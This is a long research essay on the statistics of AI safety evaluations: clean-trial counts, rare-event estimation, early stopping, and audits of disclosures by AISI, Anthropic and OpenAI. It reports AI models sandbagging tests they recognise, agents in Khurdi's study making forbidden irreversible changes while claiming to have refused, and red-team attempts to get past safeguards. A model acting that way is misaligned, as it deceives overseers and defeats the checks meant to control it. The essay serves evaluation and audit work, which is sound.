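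*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot with two or three runs per task to measure the correlation, then using the remaining budget for more tasks. It also recommends estimating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of pooling all the runs. Li and colleagues did so, and chose five repeats to limit cost. Their pilot suggested that five were enough for reliable averages across tasks, but results for individual tasks remained noisy, especially on safety.

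Repeats are still useful, because a model that can do a task may succeed at it only occasionally. Khurdi ran nine models on twenty database tasks and found no task on which a model did damage every time. Among the 13 model-task pairs that produced damage during development of the test, a single run caused no damage 80 percent of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an example in which more responses per question cut the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percent. If the claim concerns one particular task, such as breaking into one simulated network, repeats of that task are the trials it needs. The correction applies when a developer generalises from a few tasks to a whole capability.

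#### A campaign as one trial

An adaptive red-team campaign, in which each message depends on the last reply, counts as one trial. A second trial requires repeating the whole campaign with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first.

One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 fixed prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to lower the odds as much. But a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough. If the campaign would also succeed against 90 percent of acceptable models, its failure would not change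 the odds.

### Step 5: Set the strength of evidence

The 5 percent convention ignores how likely the danger was to begin with and how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's method takes account of both. It compares an unacceptable success rate, p_u, with an acceptable one, p_s. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying O, the earlier odds that the model has the unacceptable rate, by Λ gives the new odds. Kaur's rule for release allows these to be at most 1 to L, where L is how many times worse a wrongful release is than an unnecessary delay, so Λ must be at most 1/(L × O). Solving for n gives the number of clean trials:

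n ≥ ln[1/(L × O)] / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)].

In the table, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. The last column applies to a decision-maker who starts with even odds and regards a wrongful release as a hundred times worse than a delay.

| Unacceptable rate | 95% bound below that rate | Odds cut to a tenth | Odds cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
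| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The 299 trials that satisfy the convention at 1 percent reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of only about 4.5, because a model with a rate of 0.5 percent would also produce some hits in a test of that length. The evidence builds up faster if the alternative to a dangerous model is one that cannot do the task at all. In that case, about 460 trials without a hit reduce the odds by a factor of 100.

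A decision-maker's earlier beliefs affect the number of trials needed much less than a change in the unacceptable rate from 1 to 0.1 percent does. With the same costs and an unacceptable rate of 1 percent, a decision-maker who thinks the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous needs 478 clean trials, while one who thinks it has a 90 percent chance needs 1,351.

#### Where testing stops being feasible

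The required number of trials is roughly proportional to 1/p, so for any budget there is a success rate too low to rule out. If a developer can afford N trials, Kaur's approximate limit is

p_min ≈ ln(L × O) / [N(1 − r)],

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, r at one half and the costs in the last column of the table, the limit is about 1 in 11,000. For long agent tasks it is much higher. At the illustrative price of $500 per run used earlier, 1,000 runs would cost half a million dollars, and the limit would be about 0.9 percent.

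Below the limit, no number of clean trials that the developer can afford will justify release, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that any particular weapons capability falls below the limit, because nobody has measured the rates well enough. Whether a capability does so also depends on how it is tested. Better elicitation raises the rate at which a dangerous model succeeds, and a stricter grader may count partial successes that the old one ignored. Either change can make a capability detectable with an affordable number of trials. Kaur says that her argument would fail if adaptive methods could detect rare behaviour with a number of trials that grows more slowly than 1/p.

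#### Checking the test on a capable model

All these calculations use the rate at which a dangerous model would succeed under the developer's own procedure, which may be lower than the rate an expert attacker would achieve. Suppose a model succeeds 10 percent of the time with the best available tools but only 5 percent of the time with the developer's. A test of 29 trials then has a 23 percent chance of missing the capability, rather than 5 percent.

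Kaur suggests running the procedure on a model known to have the capability (a positive control), which also measures the procedure's success rate. She says laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate. The control needs enough trials too, because if the procedure succeeds on nine of ten runs, the true rate could still be as low as 61 percent at 95 percent confidence. The developer also needs to know how often the procedure gives a hit on an acceptable model, since a grader that reports hits everywhere would make a clean result look more impressive than it is.

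Even a good control may mislead if the new model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. Its success rate during the evaluation would then be lower than the control's, and more trials would not correct the error.

#### Objections to upper bounds and prior odds

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to reporting a 95 percent upper bound to be cautious. The bound can lead to worse decisions when people later treat it as the likely rate. For example, a regulator might reject a useful model because a short test left the bound at 26 percent, even though every earlier model of that type had a rate near zero. They recommend using all available knowledge about the rate, including what was known before the test.

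That is sound advice for a neutral decision-maker. But a developer that profits from a clean result has a reason to choose optimistic prior odds, and outsiders cannot check its beliefs. If the developer publishes the bound alongside the odds, readers can substitute their own prior odds.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose an attack has two independent stages, and a model fails ten trials of each. The upper bound on its success rate is 26 percent for each stage, and multiplying the two bounds gives 6.7 percent for the whole attack. But if the success rate were that high at both stages, the model would be extremely unlikely to fail all twenty trials. A joint calculation puts the upper bound for the attack at 1.9 percent. Developers that break a dangerous activity into stages should therefore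 calculate one bound for the combination.

A more basic objection is that test prompts may not resemble what attackers will try. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user messages and found that the prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how much the prompts differ from real attacks. But however many clean trials a developer runs, the bound applies only to the kind of task tested.

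### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Several methods try to estimate rates too low for direct testing by using more information from each prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt that never draws a harmful answer in one attempt may still have a small chance of doing so. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate that chance, p, for each of several hundred prompts.
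2. Convert each estimate to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to predict the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin for a release decision, since it could be the difference between a rate of 1 percent and one of 0.1 percent. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt for misuse, the method's figure was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

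The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. It also relies on only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can move the forecast. It can still need many trials per prompt. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence directly from the model's output probabilities, which takes little compute. To estimate the chance of any useful answer, they had to sample each prompt 100 times or more. For an agent that must work for hours to break into a network, there is no single sentence whose probability could be calculated, and 100 runs on each of several hundred tasks would take more compute than the direct test.

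Importance sampling makes a rare behaviour more common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. If the altered model is a hundred times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a harmful answer in the estimate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader, and they tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

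Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a modified copy of the model to produce the behaviour. In their most easily checked setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of two models, 95 percent of estimates for these events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. The larger model had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

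Importance sampling can underestimate risk. If the modified model learns only one of several ways to produce the harmful behaviour, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. The experiments in these papers also cover only what a model is willing to write or happens to write, so they don't show whether the same approach can estimate a rare ability, such as finishing a long cyberattack. For now, the methods are better suited to finding hidden risks than to replacing the 59 or 299 clean trials in a rule-out claim.

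### Stopping early

In a sequential test, the developer checks the results as they arrive and stops when they are clear enough. The simplest version allows no hits, so the developer can stop at the first one. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time would fail the test after three or four trials on average. But a model that never succeeds still needs all 59 trials for the 5 percent threshold, so stopping early saves money only on dangerous models.

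Savings can be larger when the aim is to estimate a score. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the plausible range for a score is narrow enough. In nine trial settings with about 2,000 planned runs each, the software would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the runs while changing the score by less than one percentage point on average. Gao and colleagues report a smaller saving of up to 32 percent for a sequential comparison of robot systems.

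Pilditch warns that stopping early can miss rare successes, which matter most in a test for dangerous capabilities. By default, the software stops when the range is narrower than five percentage points, but if the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, the range must be narrower than one point. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5 percent, so they did not trigger this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately. The method also assumes the tasks are in random order. If the easy tasks come first or last, stopping early will give a misleading score.

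For a rule-out claim, the stopping rule must keep the error rate at 5 percent however often the developer checks the results. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound that holds at every point in a test, so the developer can stop at any time. The bound is very wide for rare events, so its formula requires about 1,220 clean trials to show a rate below 5 percent, compared with 59 in a test of fixed length. The running score described earlier also lets the developer stop at any time, and it needs only 73 clean trials.

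## What published evaluations disclose about their trials

Ruling out a 10 percent success rate at 95 percent confidence takes 29 trials with no successes, and ruling out a 5 percent rate takes 59. The best-documented public tests of AI agents on long cyberattacks use 5 to 15 trials. Developers' own reports are harder to judge because many leave out the needed counts.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

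The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

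A test with fewer attempts could easily have missed this. A random sample of one of the ten attempts would have included no completion 70 percent of the time, a sample of two 47 percent of the time and a sample of five 8 percent. AISI would still have known how many steps the model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Partial progress can warn an evaluator that a model is getting close to completing the task even when every attempt fails.

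Those percentages are based on a fixed set of ten attempts and a true success rate of exactly 30 percent. Three completions in ten attempts are compatible with true rates from about 7 to 65 percent (an exact two-sided 95 percent interval). At the bottom of that range, five new attempts would all fail 71 percent of the time.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

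OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a summary of an earlier AISI report. AISI gave the figure as 3 of 10 in its May post and did not explain the difference. A difference of one completion greatly changes the likely result of a short test. The table shows the chance that a random selection from the ten attempts contains no completions.

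| Result on The Last Ones | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5, earlier figure) | 80% | 62% | 47% | 22% |
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, April) | 70% | 47% | 29% | 8% |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview, May) | 40% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

The Cooling Tower results, in which an older version of a model failed in April and a newer one succeeded in May, don't establish that AISI ran too few trials. AISI did not state in its April post how many attempts the older version had made at that range. If it made ten, a success rate anywhere between about 9 and 26 percent would fit both results, so luck could account for the change. But the versions were different, and the newer one also did better on The Last Ones, so we can't attribute the change to chance alone. The improvement on The Last Ones could also be due to chance, since two equally capable models with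 nine completions between them in twenty attempts would differ by at least three completions more than a third of the time.

In the April failure, the older version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the Cooling Tower network, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. More failed attempts at the same obstacle would not have settled that question.

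Some results are so lopsided that a few trials are enough. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, on a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Five successes in five runs would put a model's success rate above 55 percent, and five failures would put it below 45 percent, each at 95 percent confidence.

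### Short tests at an institute that sells nothing

AISI runs few trials even though it earns nothing from a model's release, and it now runs fewer on its easier capture-the-flag challenges. In these hacking challenges, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI averaged 10 runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and 5 for models from GPT-5 onwards.

The table shows how the number of runs varies with run length. The costs assume that each run uses its full budget at the earlier illustrative price of $5 per million tokens.

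| AISI test | Token limit per run | Runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier challenges, models up to Claude 4 Opus | 2.5 million | 10 | $12.50 |
| Easier challenges, GPT-5 to Mythos Preview | 2.5 million | 5 | $12.50 |
| Harder challenges, models since August 2025 | 50 million | 5 | $250 |
| The Last Ones, shorter runs | 10 million | 10 or 15 | $50 |
| The Last Ones, full-length runs | 100 million | 5 or 10 | $500 |

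On The Last Ones, cost seems to have limited the number of longer runs. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. AISI paid for 10 full-length runs each for some of the stronger models (Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4).

The token limit stayed the same on the easier challenges, so longer runs can't explain why the number of attempts fell there. AISI gives no reason for the fall. Staff may have had more models to test in the same time, or they may have decided that repeats were less useful. By May, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow challenges on every attempt, and another success on a task like that would add little information.

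Halving the number of runs per task also loses less than half of the information about a model's average score. If runs of the same task were as closely correlated as in the office tests by Li and colleagues (0.48), ten runs per task would give only about 10 percent more information about the average than five. The loss is much greater for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can ever do one particular task. If the model succeeds on 10 percent of attempts, the chance that it fails every run rises from 35 percent with ten runs to 59 percent with five.

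The shortage of long tasks is probably a bigger problem for AISI than the shortage of runs. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, but only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. It calculates the uncertainty by resampling tasks and runs together a thousand times, and acknowledges that a larger set of long tasks could raise or lower its estimates.

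AISI's tests also have a different purpose from a rule-out claim. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten trials, so ten trials, rather than 59, were enough to prove that it can. If it had failed all ten, that would not have proved that it couldn't.

Evaluators can therefore run few trials even when nobody would profit from finding no dangerous capability. This makes a developer's low trial count weaker evidence of a commercial motive, though a developer may have both a commercial reason to stop early and the practical reasons AISI had.

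AISI sometimes publishes the uncertainty around its scores. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on developing working exploits for known vulnerabilities. The results chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows 95 percent confidence intervals for every model.

### How often one clean run misses the problem

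The Last Ones is a single task. The best source for a wider view of how much runs differ is Khurdi's August 2026 study, which covers 2,128 runs of nine models on tasks in customer-service and IT databases. It measures harmful mistakes rather than dangerous capabilities, but in both cases an auditor can't tell from one clean run whether other runs would also be clean.

Every run began with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards, a program compared the final contents with the original and flagged irreversible changes that the task did not permit. In one task, the model had to wait for a board's approval before changing a system. Llama 3.3 70B broke this rule in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke it in 5 of 32. At least one model from each of the other four families also broke it.

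No model did damage on every run of a task, so a single clean run can miss the problem. The 80 percent miss rate given earlier is an average over the 13 combinations of a model and a task that produced damage in the development set. Khurdi then tested three models held back from development. Only five combinations produced damage in that test, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance for a reliable figure. The miss rate was 57.5 percent, or 49.4 percent if combinations with more damage count for more.

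The held-out figure is underpowered, but the development figure is also flawed, because Khurdi had calibrated the tasks on the same models and some of the records are incomplete. Khurdi recommends 57.5 percent to readers who want the number least affected by these choices. The tasks were also meant to cause damage some of the time, so neither figure measures how often one clean run would mislead an auditor in ordinary use.

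The development figure is probably too low for rare damage, because a combination entered the calculation only if it did damage at least once in eight runs. A combination that does damage in 2 percent of runs has an 85 percent chance of doing none in eight runs and being excluded. The average therefore tends to leave out the combinations whose damage a single run is most likely to miss.

Tests with few runs can also exaggerate a problem. Qwen3 32B did damage in 3 of 8 pilot runs of the approval task but in only 1 of 16 runs in Khurdi's longer test. More runs don't help if the grader misreads them. In all 12 of its damaging runs on that task, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it had refused to make the change, so a grader who read only its messages would have recorded no damage.

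### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has a criterion on uncertainty and run counts. A developer meets the minimum by publishing a suitable measure of uncertainty with each score, such as a 95 percent confidence interval. For full credit, it must also state the number of runs for each model. The standard's sample text reports an average of 47.3 percent for an invented model, with an interval of 42.1 to 52.5 and ten runs.

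To meet other criteria, a developer must report the number of test questions and the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent third party and include a statement from that party.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades how a test is reported, not the quality of the test. A developer that ran a benchmark only twice could get full credit on this criterion by saying so and giving a suitably wide interval. The standard covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, so it leaves out cyber ranges, red-teaming and human uplift studies.

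The usual formula for a standard error gives zero when there are no hits, however few the trials. Resampling the results also gives zero, because the resamples contain no hits either. A developer whose model failed all three trials could therefore report "0 percent, plus or minus 0", when the exact upper bound is 63 percent. STREAM's standard is an "appropriate" measure, so a strict reader could reject this, but the standard would be clearer if it required an exact upper bound for any test without hits.

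### How three developers scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to score the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly for some test, but no single test came close to that total. The best-reported test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

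All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. Only Google DeepMind published labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic published. No single report therefore gave readers both the labelled intervals and the expert scores they needed to judge whether the model was really above or below the experts.

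None of the developers stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. A developer that hasn't committed to a standard of proof in advance can look at its results and then decide that it has run enough trials.

More runs can't fix every problem with an evaluation. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have hit its ceiling. If so, more runs would have repeated the tie without showing the difference between the models.

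Anthropic's report included a private test with 33 questions on biological weapons. If those questions are a random sample of the subject, a score of 50 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 33 to 67 percent, even if the model gives the same answers on every run. Anthropic would need more questions to narrow that interval.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the developers had published their reports before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues also chose reports among the most detailed of their time, and they think reporting has improved since. The scores are best read as a record of what careful developers disclosed in early 2025.

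### A developer that gave its counts

Later reports can be much more specific. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, the testers repeated each text-only test until it had at least 625 prompts, for example by running 200 questions four times. They did only one run of each test that gave the model research tools; one of these tests had 199 questions and another had 600. For the chemical and biological tests, they calculated 95 percent intervals by resampling both the questions and the repeated runs, as AISI does.

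A reader can use these details to judge the minimum of 625 prompts, which counts a repeated question the same as a new one. A test could meet it by asking 33 questions 19 times each, but with a correlation of 0.48 between repeats, those 627 prompts would carry about as much information as 65 independent ones. The resampled interval would stay wide, which would reveal the problem, unless the result was clean.

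### Kaur's nine disclosures

Kaur searched nine public documents for the raw counts behind developers' safety results. She found exact numbers of both harmful cases and attempts for only one measured outcome. None of the documents reported how strongly the attempts were correlated.

The Claude 2 model card, which reports 4 harmful cases in 328 prompts, is one of the nine and is probably the exception. Kaur calculates from those numbers that between 0.3 and 3.1 percent of similar prompts would draw a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

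Kaur calls the review preliminary and doesn't say what each document contained. Her test is also narrow. A developer passes only by publishing a count of harmful outcomes, so one that published the average of ten benchmark runs, with an interval, would still fail. She works at APIsec, a security company, which might gain if developers had to commission more testing, but the documents are public, so anyone can check her count. She wrote in July 2026 that she was developing the full audit separately, and it does not appear to have come out by early December.

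Developers may well have run enough trials of inexpensive, single-answer tests but not reported them properly. Kaur also examined eight public sets of prompts for such tests, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent if every response is harmless and the prompts are close to independent. Long agent tasks are more likely to have too few trials.

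Kaur argues that developers already hold nearly all the data that a reader would need. That makes it hard to blame cost for the gaps in what they publish. Secrecy is a more plausible excuse. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, point out that important sections of the risk report for Mythos Preview are blacked out, even though the model has a long public report and was tested externally by AISI. They also cite an index of developers' transparency whose average score in 2025 was 40 out of 100, although the index covers much besides safety tests.

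Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to let authors show dangerous material to reviewers in confidence. Under their proposal, authors could no longer argue that a model is below a threshold using material they can't show even to reviewers. Trial counts would seldom need such protection. An attacker learns very little from knowing that a model failed ten times, but a reader can use that number to calculate an upper bound on its success rate.

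## How to carry out a sample-size audit

A sample-size audit checks whether enough trials support each of a developer's rule-out claims. An auditor can do the first five of its seven steps using only public documents. The last two require the developer's records and access to the model.

| Step | With public documents | With the developer's logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the claims and the decisions they supported | Read model reports, risk reports and launch posts | Add internal reports to decision-makers |
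| 2. Record the trials | Copy the published counts and mark the gaps | Fill the gaps from run records |
| 3. Fix the threshold rate | Choose it before reading the results | The same |
| 4. Calculate the bound and the chance of a miss | Try several values for missing numbers | Use the real values |
| 5. Grade each claim | Expect many claims that nobody can assess | Expect few |
| 6. Look for unreported runs | Not possible | Match every launched run to the report |
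| 7. Rerun a sample of evaluations | Possible after release, with safeguards on | Use the original model version |

### Claims and counts (steps 1 and 2)

Next to each claim, the auditor records the decision that depended on it. A claim that allowed a developer to drop a safeguard needs more evidence than one that changed nothing. Some claims are easy to overlook because the developer makes them in passing, for instance when it justifies skipping a test by saying that the new model is no more capable than an older one.

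For each evaluation, the auditor then records the trial unit, the number of tasks, the runs per task, the hits, the excluded runs, the token budget and the model version. Saving a dated copy of the source helps, since developers revise their reports. OpenAI amended its system card for GPT-6 Astra twice in late September 2026, once to reflect changes to its alignment evaluations.

A mistake about what counts as one trial can change the result greatly. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that an automated attacker built by Gray Swan made 150 attempts per task to get past the model's safeguards and never succeeded. If the attacker started afresh each time, the upper bound on its success rate is 2 percent for each task. If it learned from each failure, the 150 attempts count as one trial, and the bound is 95 percent.

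The rule for excluding runs should not depend on their outcome. *CoSec* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, allows a retry only if a request fails before the agent has produced anything to score, and never replaces a completed outcome because it was unsafe. Khurdi counts a run that crashes partway as damage if the agent had already done damage. Otherwise, the run counts as harmless in the main figure and as damage in a separate worst-case figure. An auditor can count hits the same way.

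### The threshold rate (step 3)

Developers usually describe their thresholds in words. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Google defines a Critical Capability Level in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Neither definition gives a success rate.

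If the developer states no rate, the auditor has to choose one, preferably based on the harm and the number of attempts an attacker could make. If nobody can estimate that number, the auditor can grade the claim at 10, 5 and 1 percent and publish all three grades. Either way, the auditor should choose the rate or rates before seeing the results. An auditor who has already read the report can ask a colleague who hasn't read it to make the choice.

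The auditor also has to define the rate precisely in advance. Khurdi had committed to testing whether the "pooled" chance that a single run misses damage was above 50 percent. That wording fit both averages given earlier, 57.5 and 49.4 percent, which fall on either side of the threshold, so Khurdi could only disclose the ambiguity.

### Bounds and grades (steps 4 and 5)

The auditor calculates the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate, corrects it for correlation between runs of the same task, and works out how often a model at the threshold rate would have passed the same test. The claim then gets one of three grades:

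- **Supported:** the corrected bound is below the threshold rate.
- **Unsupported:** the numbers are available, and the bound is at or above the threshold rate.
- **Not assessable:** a number is missing, and plausible values for it would lead to different grades, or the claim does not rest on trials at all.

For a claim that compares two models, the question in place of the bound is whether chance could explain the difference.

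A missing number matters only if it could change the grade. If a developer reports no hits in 12 runs but not how many tasks it used, the claim is unsupported at a threshold of 10 percent regardless of the number of tasks. Even if the 12 runs were on 12 unrelated tasks, the upper bound on the hit rate would be 22 percent.

A claim graded "unsupported" lacks sufficient evidence, but the model may well be harmless. The auditor should publish how many claims received each grade and how many were "not assessable". If the auditor reported only the share of assessable claims that were supported, a developer could raise its score by withholding trial counts, because a developer that reports five trials gets a bad grade while one that publishes no count gets no grade.

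### Claude Opus 5

The most serious claim in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is that the model does not cross CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic reached its conclusion largely because it judged Opus 5 weaker in this area than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

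Two decisions depended on that comparison. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same protections as the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also limited its chemical and biological testing to automated evaluations, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials, on the grounds that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5.

The automated tests did not show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. Anthropic ran two kinds of test relevant to CB-2, with eight attempts per model in each condition. In one, the model studied measurements of RNA sequences and designed new ones. Opus 5's average beat three-quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken the test, and it did about as well as Mythos 5. In the other, the model predicted which altered virus shells would assemble properly, and Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in every condition. On the RNA task, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most measures when both could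 study earlier attempts. But with eight runs per model, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so a slight gap could easily be chance.

Anthropic's other evidence came from a small experiment. A model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 ran once and produced all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings. In one run, it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced none.

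Opus 5's two failed runs give an upper bound of 78 percent on its success rate. A model that completed the task half the time would fail twice in a row 25 percent of the time. The comparison with Mythos 5 is just as weak. If the two models were equally good and one of the three runs succeeded, the success would have a one in three chance of being Mythos 5's. With one run of Mythos 5, Anthropic would have needed 19 failed runs of Opus 5 to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Three runs of each model would also have been enough if Mythos 5 had succeeded every time and Opus 5 never had.

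CB-2 has no stated success rate, but the grade would be "unsupported" at any threshold below 78 percent. The comparison with Mythos 5 also helps only if that model is below the threshold, so the auditor has to check the evidence for it too.

Anthropic can reply that it learned more from the three runs than whether they succeeded. Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in both of its runs, and Anthropic had seen the model do this elsewhere. A repeated, recognisable failure is better evidence than two unexplained ones. But a user might be able to fix the problem with a different prompt, and the final model might behave differently from the early snapshot.

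The grades for other statements in the card vary widely. The two in the table about exploits are comparisons with Mythos 5.

| Statement about Opus 5 | Published numbers | What they show | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker at exploiting Firefox flaws | 131 of 250 runs, against 221 of 250 | Gap of 36 points, too large for chance | Supported |
| Weaker at exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 99 exploits in 410 runs, against 132 | Gap of 8 points, clear only if correlation is low | Not assessable: no results for each flaw |
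| Below CB-2 | 0 of 2 runs, against 1 of 1 | Upper bound of 78% | Unsupported |
| Did not finish Cooling Tower | No completions, attempts not given | Upper bound of 26% for 10 attempts, 45% for 5 | Not assessable: count missing |
| Below the threshold for automated AI research | Staff experience and internal measures | No success rate to calculate | Not assessable: no trials |

In the Firefox test, each model made five attempts from each of 50 starting points. Even if all five attempts from the same starting point always gave the same result, leaving 50 independent trials, the gap would be more than four times its standard error. Anthropic did not publish the correlation between attempts, but the grade would be the same whatever it was.

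Correlation between runs on the same flaw does matter in the V8 test, which covered 41 flaws with ten runs on each. If the runs were independent, the gap between the two models would be 2.6 times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. With the correlation of 0.48 from the office tests described earlier, the gap would be only 1.1 times its standard error. Both models attacked the same flaws, so comparing their results flaw by flaw might show whether the gap is real, but Anthropic's table gives only totals.

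Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI, which ran the test, reported that Opus 5 did not finish it and drew no strong conclusion about Opus 5's ability to attack such systems. AISI was right to be cautious. If the two models were equally good and Opus 5 also had ten attempts, all three completions would come from Mythos Preview about 11 percent of the time. If Opus 5 had five attempts, this would happen about 26 percent of the time. The result should lower Anthropic's grade only if Anthropic used it to justify a decision.

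For automated AI research, Anthropic used to rely on a set of "rule-out" tasks. Opus 5 exceeds the human-level thresholds on all but two of them, so Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model. Counting trials can't test a judgment based on that experience, but outsiders with enough access can. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

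### OpenAI's Astra

The same procedure gives a very different result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI never ruled out Critical cyber capabilities, so there is no cyber rule-out claim to grade. The auditor would instead look for trial counts in what OpenAI says about biological and chemical weapons and about AI self-improvement.

OpenAI made no claim about cyber capabilities that too few trials could undermine, so it would be unfair to treat its result as better than Anthropic's. An auditor comparing developers should report how many rule-out claims each one made alongside its grades.

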